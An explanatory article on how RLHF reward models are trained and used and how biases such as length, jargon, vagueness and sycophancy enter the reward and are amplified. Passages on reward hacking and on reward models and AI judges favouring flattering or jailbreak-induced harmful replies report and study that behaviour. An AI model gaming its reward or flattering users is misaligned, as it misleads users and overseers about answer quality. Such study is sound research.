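# Bias in reward models and the cost of retraining them for each task

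## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use one in the later stages of training a language model, when it already writes fluent text but still has to learn which answers people prefer. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. In that last step the language model is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

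In most of reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward by hand. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and nothing otherwise. Nobody can write a rule like that for a good short poem or a kind reply to someone panicking about a presentation. But people can say which of two poems they prefer, and they find this far easier than writing a good one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimisation methods back to control theory, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy over a run. The methods are now applied to language, where success has no such definition, so they treat a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate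 representation of human values.

### From a choice to a score

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern for later work, in three stages. According to Lambert, developers following this recipe first fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. In the second stage, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and in the third it ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

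Lambert prints two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a plan with headings and lists, which adds morning light, advice for lying awake and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose an annotator sees both and picks the longer one. In an early project at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, annotators recorded such choices on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Before training, the developers reduced the eight points to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one. The preference dataset stores each prompt with its two answers and their label. The label only compares the two answers,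 so both may be wrong, with the chosen one less so.

To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a hidden strength and takes the probability that one item beats another to be its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

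If two answers have equal scores, each is predicted to win half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher, it is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt, the data also don't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

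The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training adjusts the parameters to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over the dataset:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the untrained model scores the one-sentence sleep answer one point above the longer one, which the annotator chose, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. When the longer answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31, and when it leads by two, the loss is 0.13. The gradient also shrinks, because it is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order, which falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and then to 0.12. Developers commonly train on the data for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. They can also get more than one pair from each prompt. InstructGPT's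 annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Disagreement among annotators shrinks the gap between two answers' scores. If 73 people in 100 prefer the longer sleep answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. The gap is the same whether 73 people firmly want detail and 27 firmly want brevity, or all 100 are torn and would each pick the longer answer 73 times out of 100. Giving each answer a single score also means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, although Lambert notes that measured preferences don't always follow this rule. Lambert and colleagues say that one of the assumptions RLHF inherited from older fields is that any preference can be quantified and measured, and they regard it as far from settled.

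### From a score to a changed policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first and the other three are discarded, so each reply takes about four times the computation. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Successful versions have generated ten to thirty or more answers per prompt.

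Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters directly. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, say a question about waking in the night, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm compares that score with the policy's average score. It then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) of an above-average answer become more probable, and those of a below-average answer less probable. This repeats for thousands of batches or more. The annotator's choice between the two sleep answers affects the policy only through the scores that the reward model gives to answers to other questions, and no annotator has read those answers.

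Without some restraint, the optimisation would carry the policy away from the competent model it began as, towards anything at all that scores highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, averaged over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

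This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and dividing by β turns the task into minimising the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is that distribution:

optimal policy(y | x) = starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

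Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible answer, and training only approaches the solution.

The value of β determines how strongly the optimal policy favours higher-scoring answers. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 1, a β of 1 makes the policy favour the higher-scoring one by 73 to 27, the same split as among the annotators. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 88 to 12. With β at 0.1 it is more than 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost always chooses an answer that 27 in 100 annotators did not prefer. A low β amplifies a reward gap in this way whether the gap comes from sound advice or from a preference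 for bullet points.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, with no explanation of why the answer received that score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places it in a "discriminative" family, along with variants that take two answers at once or return several scores.

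A generative reward model writes out a judgement, from which developers read a score or a ranking. In the simplest version, they give an ordinary language model the user's question, two answers and instructions on how to judge, and take the verdict from the end of its reply. Other developers use the probability that the model assigns to the word for each verdict. Under one well-known set of instructions, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge must consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and must not be swayed by the length or order of the answers. This design therefore already allows for criteria written in words. However, Lambert finds that generative models tend to score lower than the established kind on tests built for reward models.

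Training the policy directly on comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), also produces an implicit reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward r of an answer as β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can use the rest in the Bradley-Terry loss without training a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues note that implicit reward models are generally worse at judging answers than explicitly trained ones. DPO also learns from the same chosen and rejected answers as an explicit reward model would, so it cannot recover anything the labels left out.

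### The argument for supplying the criterion later

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, a paper of June 2025, build a case against the standard procedure on just this loss of information. Laid out as numbered premises, their reasoning runs:

1. A fixed preference dataset records which answers people chose, but not their reasons.
2. Training therefore ties the reward to reasons that nobody supplied, and some of them are wrong.
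3. Tasks differ in their criterion, the standard by which one answer counts as better than another.
4. So each task needs its own comparisons and its own reward model.
5. Collecting comparisons and retraining costs too much to do for every task.

They conclude that people should state the criterion in ordinary language when they use the reward model, much as they already give instructions to a chatbot. Their own system is a generative reward model that works this way. They claim it achieves a state-of-the-art result on a standard benchmark, which would make it an exception to Lambert's generalisation.

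Every one of these premises is disputable. Leaving out annotators' reasons is a habit of data collection, not a necessity. Yu and colleagues say only that most datasets drop the rationale, and Lambert mentions schemes in which annotators mark individual parts of an answer or write their feedback in sentences. A missing reason also does not have to lead the reward model to a wrong one. The annotator's choice in the sleep example fits "more useful advice" and "more bullet points" equally well, but a dataset that also held pairs in which a short, accurate answer beat a long, padded one would distinguish between the two explanations. How often real datasets include such pairs is an empirical question.

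Yu and colleagues illustrate how tasks differ with a customer-service chatbot, which may need to be brief, and a research assistant, which may need to go into detail. Because a reward model scores the prompt and the answer together, it could in principle learn to reward brevity after a customer's query and detail after a researcher's. The difference is a problem for a single reward model when the same prompt and answers should rank differently for each task, which is the case Yu and colleagues have in mind. Users of either product could ask the question about sleep, and a score computed from the prompt and the answer alone must then be wrong for one of the products.

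Even there, there are alternatives to collecting a new dataset and training a new reward model. Zhong and colleagues describe a scalar model that uses system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to handle preference data from different domains, and another model that scores several objectives and weights them to suit the task. The cost also depends on who labels the data. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use labels from a language model, or use a reward model that someone else has trained.

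Developers started training reward models on comparisons because people could not write down what makes an answer good. Supplying the criterion in words brings back that problem, since someone has to write it. "Be brief" may be enough for a customer-service chatbot, but a person choosing between two drafts of a poem may not be able to put all their reasons into a sentence.

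## What counts as bias in a reward

Yu and colleagues claim that reward models often learn the wrong reasons for people's choices. Whether a reason is wrong depends on the criterion the reward is meant to follow, so calling a reward biased requires stating that criterion first. A reward bias is a systematic difference in reward that the intended criterion does not justify. "Systematic" means that the difference recurs in the same direction across many prompts.

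### Three kinds of reward bias

The best-known kind of bias is reliance on a spurious feature, a property of answers that correlates with preference in the data but isn't a reason for it. Yu and colleagues mention reward models that favour long answers over accurate ones. Annotators who care about accuracy would reject that ranking, so the reward is wrong even by their own standard.

Over-representing some annotators is a different fault, because the reward model may have learned those annotators' reasons perfectly well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, argue that developers mostly rely on a small, selected group of annotators and so treat that group's preferences as everyone's. Their experiments can't show how large the skew is in practice, because they had no real crowd data and used a commercial language model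 to play various personas instead.

A reward is rigid when it suits one task but is wrong for another. The annotators may fairly represent the original product's users and have good reasons for their judgments. The fault appears only when a developer reuses the same scores for a product with a different criterion.

Each kind of bias needs a different remedy. More varied pairs can weaken a spurious preference for length, as in the sleep example, but they would not correct over-representation, which calls for other annotators or different weights on the existing ones. Neither change would fix rigidity, because the reward model would still have no input that identifies the task.

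### One pair of answers, two products

Suppose someone asks why their phone's battery runs down so quickly in winter. A short answer explains in two sentences that cold slows the chemistry inside the battery and that keeping the phone in an inside pocket will help. A detailed answer gives the same advice, then explains why the phone can switch off with charge left and why charging a frozen battery can permanently damage it. Both answers are correct. A phone maker's customer-service chatbot and a research assistant could each receive this exact question.

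A reward model scores the detailed answer one point higher. The criterion justifies that extra point for the research assistant, whose users want an explanation, but not for the chatbot, whose users want to fix the problem quickly. A developer who reused the research assistant's reward model for the chatbot would have a rigid reward. If the model scored the short answer higher instead, the criterion would justify the difference for the chatbot but not for the research assistant.

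The detailed answer is also longer, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether its length or its content earned the extra point. To find out, the developer could pad the short answer to the same length by repeating its advice and adding pleasantries. If the padded version outscores the original, the reward model is rewarding length itself. That is a bias in both products, because users don't want repetition even from a research assistant.

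The chatbot's criterion includes brevity, so length itself counts against an answer. For the research assistant, length is at most a sign that an answer contains the facts its users want. Rewarding extra facts is therefore right for the research assistant but wrong for the chatbot, at least when the customer has no use for them.

### Noise, disagreement and reward hacking

Annotators sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose they would choose the better of two answers 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, but accidentally record the opposite choice in one comparison out of ten. The better answer is then recorded as the choice 80% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.4, but that answer still scores higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the random part of people's judgements is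 independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then, under mild conditions and with enough comparisons, the learned scores rank the answers by their average value to the judges.

Human labelling errors count as bias when they lean in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many labellers do this, collecting more labels from them only strengthens the reward model's tendency to score confident answers highly.

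People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means that two ratings of the same response are no more alike than ratings of different responses. Each psychiatrist leaned in a consistent direction, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks. Treating their disagreement as noise would mean averaging those frameworks. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, say it is unclear how to collect feedback without bias when preferences are this subjective.

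A reward model's accuracy does not distinguish between slips, honest disagreement and bias. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75%, and the remaining cases could come from any one of the three or a mixture of them.

Reward hacking is behaviour that a policy learns, so a reward model can be biased without being hacked. A reward model that gives extra points for padding is biased as soon as its training ends, but the hacking starts when a policy learns to pad. If a developer only uses that model to choose between answers of equal length, the bias does no harm. Hacking also doesn't require a systematic bias. Lambert and colleagues recommend searching for strings of text that receive unexpectedly high or low scores. Such strings may never occur in ordinary answers, but a policy that finds a high-scoring one during training can exploit it.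 According to Lamparth and colleagues, existing definitions of reward hacking depend on whether optimising a given reward leads to an acceptable policy. They extend the term to cover "reward bias substitution", in which correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another.

### A formal definition of a spurious feature

The padding test is an informal version of a definition that Lamparth and colleagues give. It starts from a list of measurable features of answers, such as length, number of facts and politeness, and from a collection of prompts and answers on which to check the reward, which they call the audit distribution. Hold the prompt and every feature except one fixed. The remaining feature is spurious if the average true reward is the same whatever value that feature takes. For length, the condition is

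average true reward given (prompt, other features, length) = average true reward given (prompt, other features).

An answer's true reward is how well it meets the intended criterion, which nobody observes directly. A feature such as length is "structurally relevant" if the feature itself affects the true reward, and spurious if it does not. This classification depends on the criterion and not on the reward model. A reward model is biased when its scores rely on a spurious feature.

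Whether an attribute counts as spurious depends on which other attributes are on the list. If the list includes the number of facts, length may be spurious for the research assistant, since a longer answer with the same facts is no better. Once the number of facts is removed, length predicts the true reward because long answers tend to contain more facts. Length then counts as structurally relevant, even though the answers and the criterion haven't changed.

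The features must also be able to vary separately. For almost every answer, there must be another possible answer that differs on a given feature but matches on all the others. Otherwise the other features would determine that feature, and it would count as spurious by default. Lamparth and colleagues concede that real text doesn't always allow this. For instance, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

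Length is also hard to classify because it is partly a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. In causal terms, a spurious feature affects the true reward only through other features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues think that length also contributes directly, by making an answer more comprehensive, while some of its effect runs through hedging and flattery. Under their all-or-nothing definition, length will generally count as structurally relevant, including the part that is mere padding. They accept this as the cautious choice. They also point out that anyone trying to remove a length bias is treating length as spurious. That would be wrong for the customer-service chatbot, because a reward that did not depend on length would still fail to favour the short answer.

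### Why more comparisons may not settle the matter

Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the answer with more facts is also longer, by exactly 50 words per extra fact. One reward function gives a point per fact, another gives a point per 50 words, and a third gives half a point per fact and half a point per 50 words. All three produce the same score gap on every pair, and therefore the same loss, however large the dataset is. They differ only on answers that don't follow the dataset's pattern. If two answers contain the same facts but one has 100 extra words of padding, the fact-counting function predicts a tie, the word-counting function predicts that the padded answer wins 88% of the time, and the mixed function predicts 73%.

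The same ambiguity is well known in reinforcement learning for games. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can learn to run right when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites this as an example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal, and uses the term "reward confusion" for a model's reliance on spurious correlations when it learns a reward.

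Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem if the test pairs follow the same pattern as the training pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) showed this on three benchmark tasks. The learned rewards had high test accuracy but led to poor behaviour once a policy optimised them, even with large amounts of preference data.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that comparisons leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. This is right for more comparisons of the same sort. In real datasets, however, length and quality are rarely perfectly correlated, and the pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one do carry information. A thousand pairs built to separate padding from facts could teach a reward model more about length than another million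 ordinary ones. But the developer has to suspect that length is a problem, and the annotators have to avoid favoring answers for their length when they label the new pairs.

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies, because training also depends on how much the rewards differ. If the differences are all twice as large in one model as in the other, switching to that model has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

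### What pooled comparisons recover

Return to the battery question, and suppose that 60% of the judges choose the short answer nine times in ten while the other 40% choose the detailed one nine times in ten. The share of all choices that go to the short answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and the reward gap that fits it is log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. Fitted separately, the groups would have gaps of 2.2 in favour of the short answer and 2.2 in favour of the detailed one. The pooled figure describes neither group, and it isn't the weighted average of their gaps either, which would be 0.44. It would fit a population of people who hardly care which answer they get. More labels of this kind would not resolve the ambiguity, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator. Rankings of three or more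 answers are necessary for that.

If β is 0.1 and both answers start out equally probable, the optimal policy turns this small gap into a 96% share for the short answer. Which answer the gap favors depends entirely on who the judges are. If 40% of them had preferred the short answer and 60% the detailed one, the gap would be the same size but favor the detailed answer. So if the annotators split 60 to 40 and the product's users split 40 to 60, the over-representation of people who prefer the short answer has reversed the ranking.

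Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the judge's group as a case of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgement without being an input to the reward model. Other examples are the judge's mood, the date and the instructions the judge was following. They prove that a reward model fitted with the standard loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here is the average probability that an answer beats another answer from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any form, so real training only approximates this ranking.

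The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose judges rank the short answer, the detailed one and a new exhaustive one with pages of references, and make no mistakes. Of these judges, 60% rank the short answer first, the detailed one second and the exhaustive one last, while 40% rank the detailed one first, the exhaustive one second and the short one last.

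| Answer | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats exhaustive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Exhaustive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above the short one, although 60% of the judges prefer the short one. Its reward is raised by beating another answer that no judge ranked first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a tendency to favour consensus and smooth over sharp disagreement, and suggests that it may partly explain why some chatbots feel like a "safe average".

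The result changes if a single evaluator labels each comparison, as in work by Xiao and colleagues cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). RLHF then respects pairwise majorities, so an answer that beats every other answer, as the short one does here, ranks first.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a small nuisance, and 20 to the rest. Including it has an average value of 3.2, but 80% of users choose to leave it out, so the reward model scores leaving it out 1.4 higher than including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover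 the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples of every pair.

A real dataset from Anthropic shows the effect of mixed instructions. Annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Reward models trained on these labels were tested on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The model trained on the harmlessness labels did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply for 25.1%. In principle, a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applies, since harmful requests usually look different from ordinary ones. Jailbreak prompts disguise the request, which may be why the combined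 model does badly on them.

### Whether some average is unavoidable

A developer might object that none of this is bias. A product that serves everyone has to give some answer to the battery question, and if it can't tell its users apart, any answer will disappoint some of them. On this view, a reward that reflects a compromise is working as intended.

A compromise isn't a bias merely because it departs from what some group wants. But preferences can be combined in different ways, and the Borda count, a majority vote and the average value to users can each put a different answer first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons yields the result of an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference, and that this result depends on how the developer samples the comparisons, models the labels and sets the loss. One unstated presumption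 of RLHF, according to Lambert and colleagues, is that a single model can represent many users by aggregation. They warn that averaging can suppress the views of under-represented groups. If a developer wanted the Pell Grant information to reach students who need it, but most of the training comparisons favored answers without it, the reward is biased relative to the developer's own criterion.

No aggregation rule is clearly the right one, however. Using average value would protect the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Under the Borda count, people can gain by lying. In the example with three answers, the 60% could claim to like the detailed answer least, which would cut its average to 40% and put the short answer first. Developers can also avoid averaging where judgements conflict.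 Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, then used the low end of the spread. On the mixed Anthropic data, this lowered the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

Developers can often tell their users apart, though the objection also assumes they can't. Users may state what they want, or the developer may know which product they are using. Giving everyone the short battery answer matches 58% of the judges' choices, while giving each group the answer it usually prefers matches 90%. Lambert and colleagues suggest letting users choose a model that matches their preferences, though they expect many technical difficulties.

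## How a fixed dataset puts bias into a reward, and how training enlarges it

A slight preference for a feature in the labels can lead to a policy that shows that feature in almost every answer. Ordinary preference data makes it hard to see how the bias gets from the labels into the reward, because the two answers in a comparison usually differ in many ways at once.

### Five features, changed one at a time

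In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's opinion) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

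To make a pair, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original, so that both versions would contain the small unrelated changes that any rewrite introduces. They made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written research questions about language technology.

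Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. Four openly available reward models then scored the same pairs.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while the majority preferred it in 20.9%. They scored the vague version higher in about 61%. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon, and on an average of 39.4% across all five features.

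On structure, the reward models scored lists above prose in 89.5% of pairs, but the human judges chose lists about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models' preference for lists is not a reward bias if the intended criterion is what these judges wanted, although the 89.5% rate alone makes it look like the worst bias of the five. On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but often in different pairs, so the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

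Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

Some of the disagreement on individual pairs must be due to chance, because the human judges often disagreed among themselves. The agreement rates in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper imply that all three judges agreed on only about one length pair in six. (Three judges choosing at random between two answers would all agree one time in four, although these judges could also call a tie.) The gap between the overall rates, 60.1% against 33.7%, is firmer evidence of a length bias than the count of mismatched pairs.

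### Whether the training data explain it

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at the pairs in which only one answer had a given feature. The answer with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time.

They then correlated the features with the choices on the matched pairs. The correlation averaged −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for a reward model. They conclude that training can turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

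That reading fits jargon best. The training labels slightly favored jargon, the human judges mostly rejected it, and the reward models ended up in between. The reading fits structure badly, because structure had the largest reported imbalance in the training data, yet reward models and people agreed on it. An imbalance in the labels is therefore a poor guide to where a reward model will go wrong. Part of the gap between reward models and people may also have a simpler explanation. Skywork combines several older datasets, and whoever supplied its labels may have had different standards from the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues hired. A reward model that had faithfully learned the labelers' standards would still disagree with those judges.

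Their retraining experiment tests this more directly, because it changes the data and measures the effect on the scores. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. In the jargon pairs, for example, the chosen answer was plain and the rejected one was full of jargon. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

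| Feature | Change in how often the version with the feature scored higher | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

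Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Almost all of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but the change in disagreement was within the margin of error. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly, also within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, which is to be expected because the feature appears only in the losing answer of every new pair, so training on these pairs lowers the score of a list even where people want one.

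They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. The reward models then scored the longer version higher in 45.2% of pairs and the jargon version higher in just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

Retraining on a few hundred pairs can remove much of a reward model's preference for jargon or vagueness, without new human labels. This doesn't show that the original labels created the preference, because the same retraining would presumably work if the preference had come from the language models that developers built the reward models on.

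### What a reward model learns by rote

The matched pairs measure what a finished reward model scores highly. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied how the model learns those preferences. They asked which human choices a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it gets right only after training on them.

For each pair of answers, their measure compares the average probability that the reward model gives to the human choice when the pair was in its training data with the average when it was not. If the first is 90% and the second 40%, the reward model has memorised the pair rather than learned a rule that covers it.

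They applied this to two datasets in which people chat with language models and judge the replies. In PRISM, about 1,400 people scored answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. In the English-language part of COMMUNITY that they used, about 770 people picked the best of four answers from a single model. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times, including each person's comparisons in the training data for 20 runs and leaving them out of the other five. Because they left out all of a person's comparisons together, instead of scattered ones, no reward model was tested on people whose preferences it had already been trained on.

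Verhoeven and colleagues then tested which properties of a pair predict memorisation. They used 84 features of the answers, such as length, politeness and emotion, along with what the datasets record about the people and the models. Together these accounted for 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

The margin of a person's preference was among the strongest predictors of memorisation in both PRISM and COMMUNITY. When the margin was wide, a reward model that had trained on the pair got it right with great confidence, but a wide margin helped much less without that training. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorise only close or controversial ones. The PRISM result follows partly from their training loss, which required a wider reward gap when the person's margin was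 wider. The loss had no such term for COMMUNITY, where they had to estimate margins from other people's choices, but margin was the strongest predictor there too.

In PRISM, which model wrote each answer mattered even more. The reward models gave higher scores to the style of the models that users liked best overall. They did badly on unseen pairs where a usually less popular model had written the better answer, and got such pairs right only by memorising them.

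In COMMUNITY, the comparable predictor was a group of users, those with at most a secondary education. Reward models predicted their choices poorly unless trained on their comparisons. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics, so they treat the effect as an artifact of how the dataset was collected. But since education and recruitment wave nearly coincide, the data can't rule out that these people simply wanted different answers. In that case, the reward models had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to a minority.

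For unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple cues, giving higher scores to longer, more complex answers and to answers that complied with the request. They handled the pairs in which people had chosen a brief answer or a refusal mainly by memorising them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs include some whose chosen answer is a single word.

This matters for training a policy because the policy writes new answers, which the reward model has not memorised. The reward model's accuracy on the exceptions in its training data does not help it score these answers, but the cues for length and compliance still apply. A reward model that scores well on its training pairs may therefore give a policy a cruder signal than those scores suggest.

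Verhoeven and colleagues didn't train a policy, though, and their results are associations, not proof of cause. They deliberately trained each reward model for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. Developers who stop after one pass should see less memorisation. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, although a check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

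### A hypothesis about tired and distressed raters

Annotators' working conditions might also shift the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that whole teams may shift together because they share an employer, a schedule and a stream of prompts. They set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but report no data, so this remains a hypothesis. Most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job from comparing answers.

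Their arithmetic applies to any pressure that pushes labels in one direction, even if the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose raters make 20% of judgements under strain, and strain adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing the comforting answer. The share of judgements favouring the comforting answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. If judgements are also correlated within teams, the dataset contains less information than its size suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 in teams of 200, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

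### From 55% of labels to 98% of answers

A shift of a few points sounds harmless. Whether it stays small depends on how hard the developer optimises the policy.

Suppose annotators compare answers that are equally good apart from length, and choose the longer one 55% of the time. The reward gap that fits this is log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2, so the reward model gives the long answer a bonus of 0.2. With β, the weight on the drift penalty, at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by

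exp(0.2 / 0.05) = exp(4) ≈ 54.6.

If the policy started out giving each answer half the time, it now gives the long one 98% of the time, or 54.6 times for every short one. With a gap of 0.12, which corresponds to the 53% in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, it would give the long one 92% of the time.

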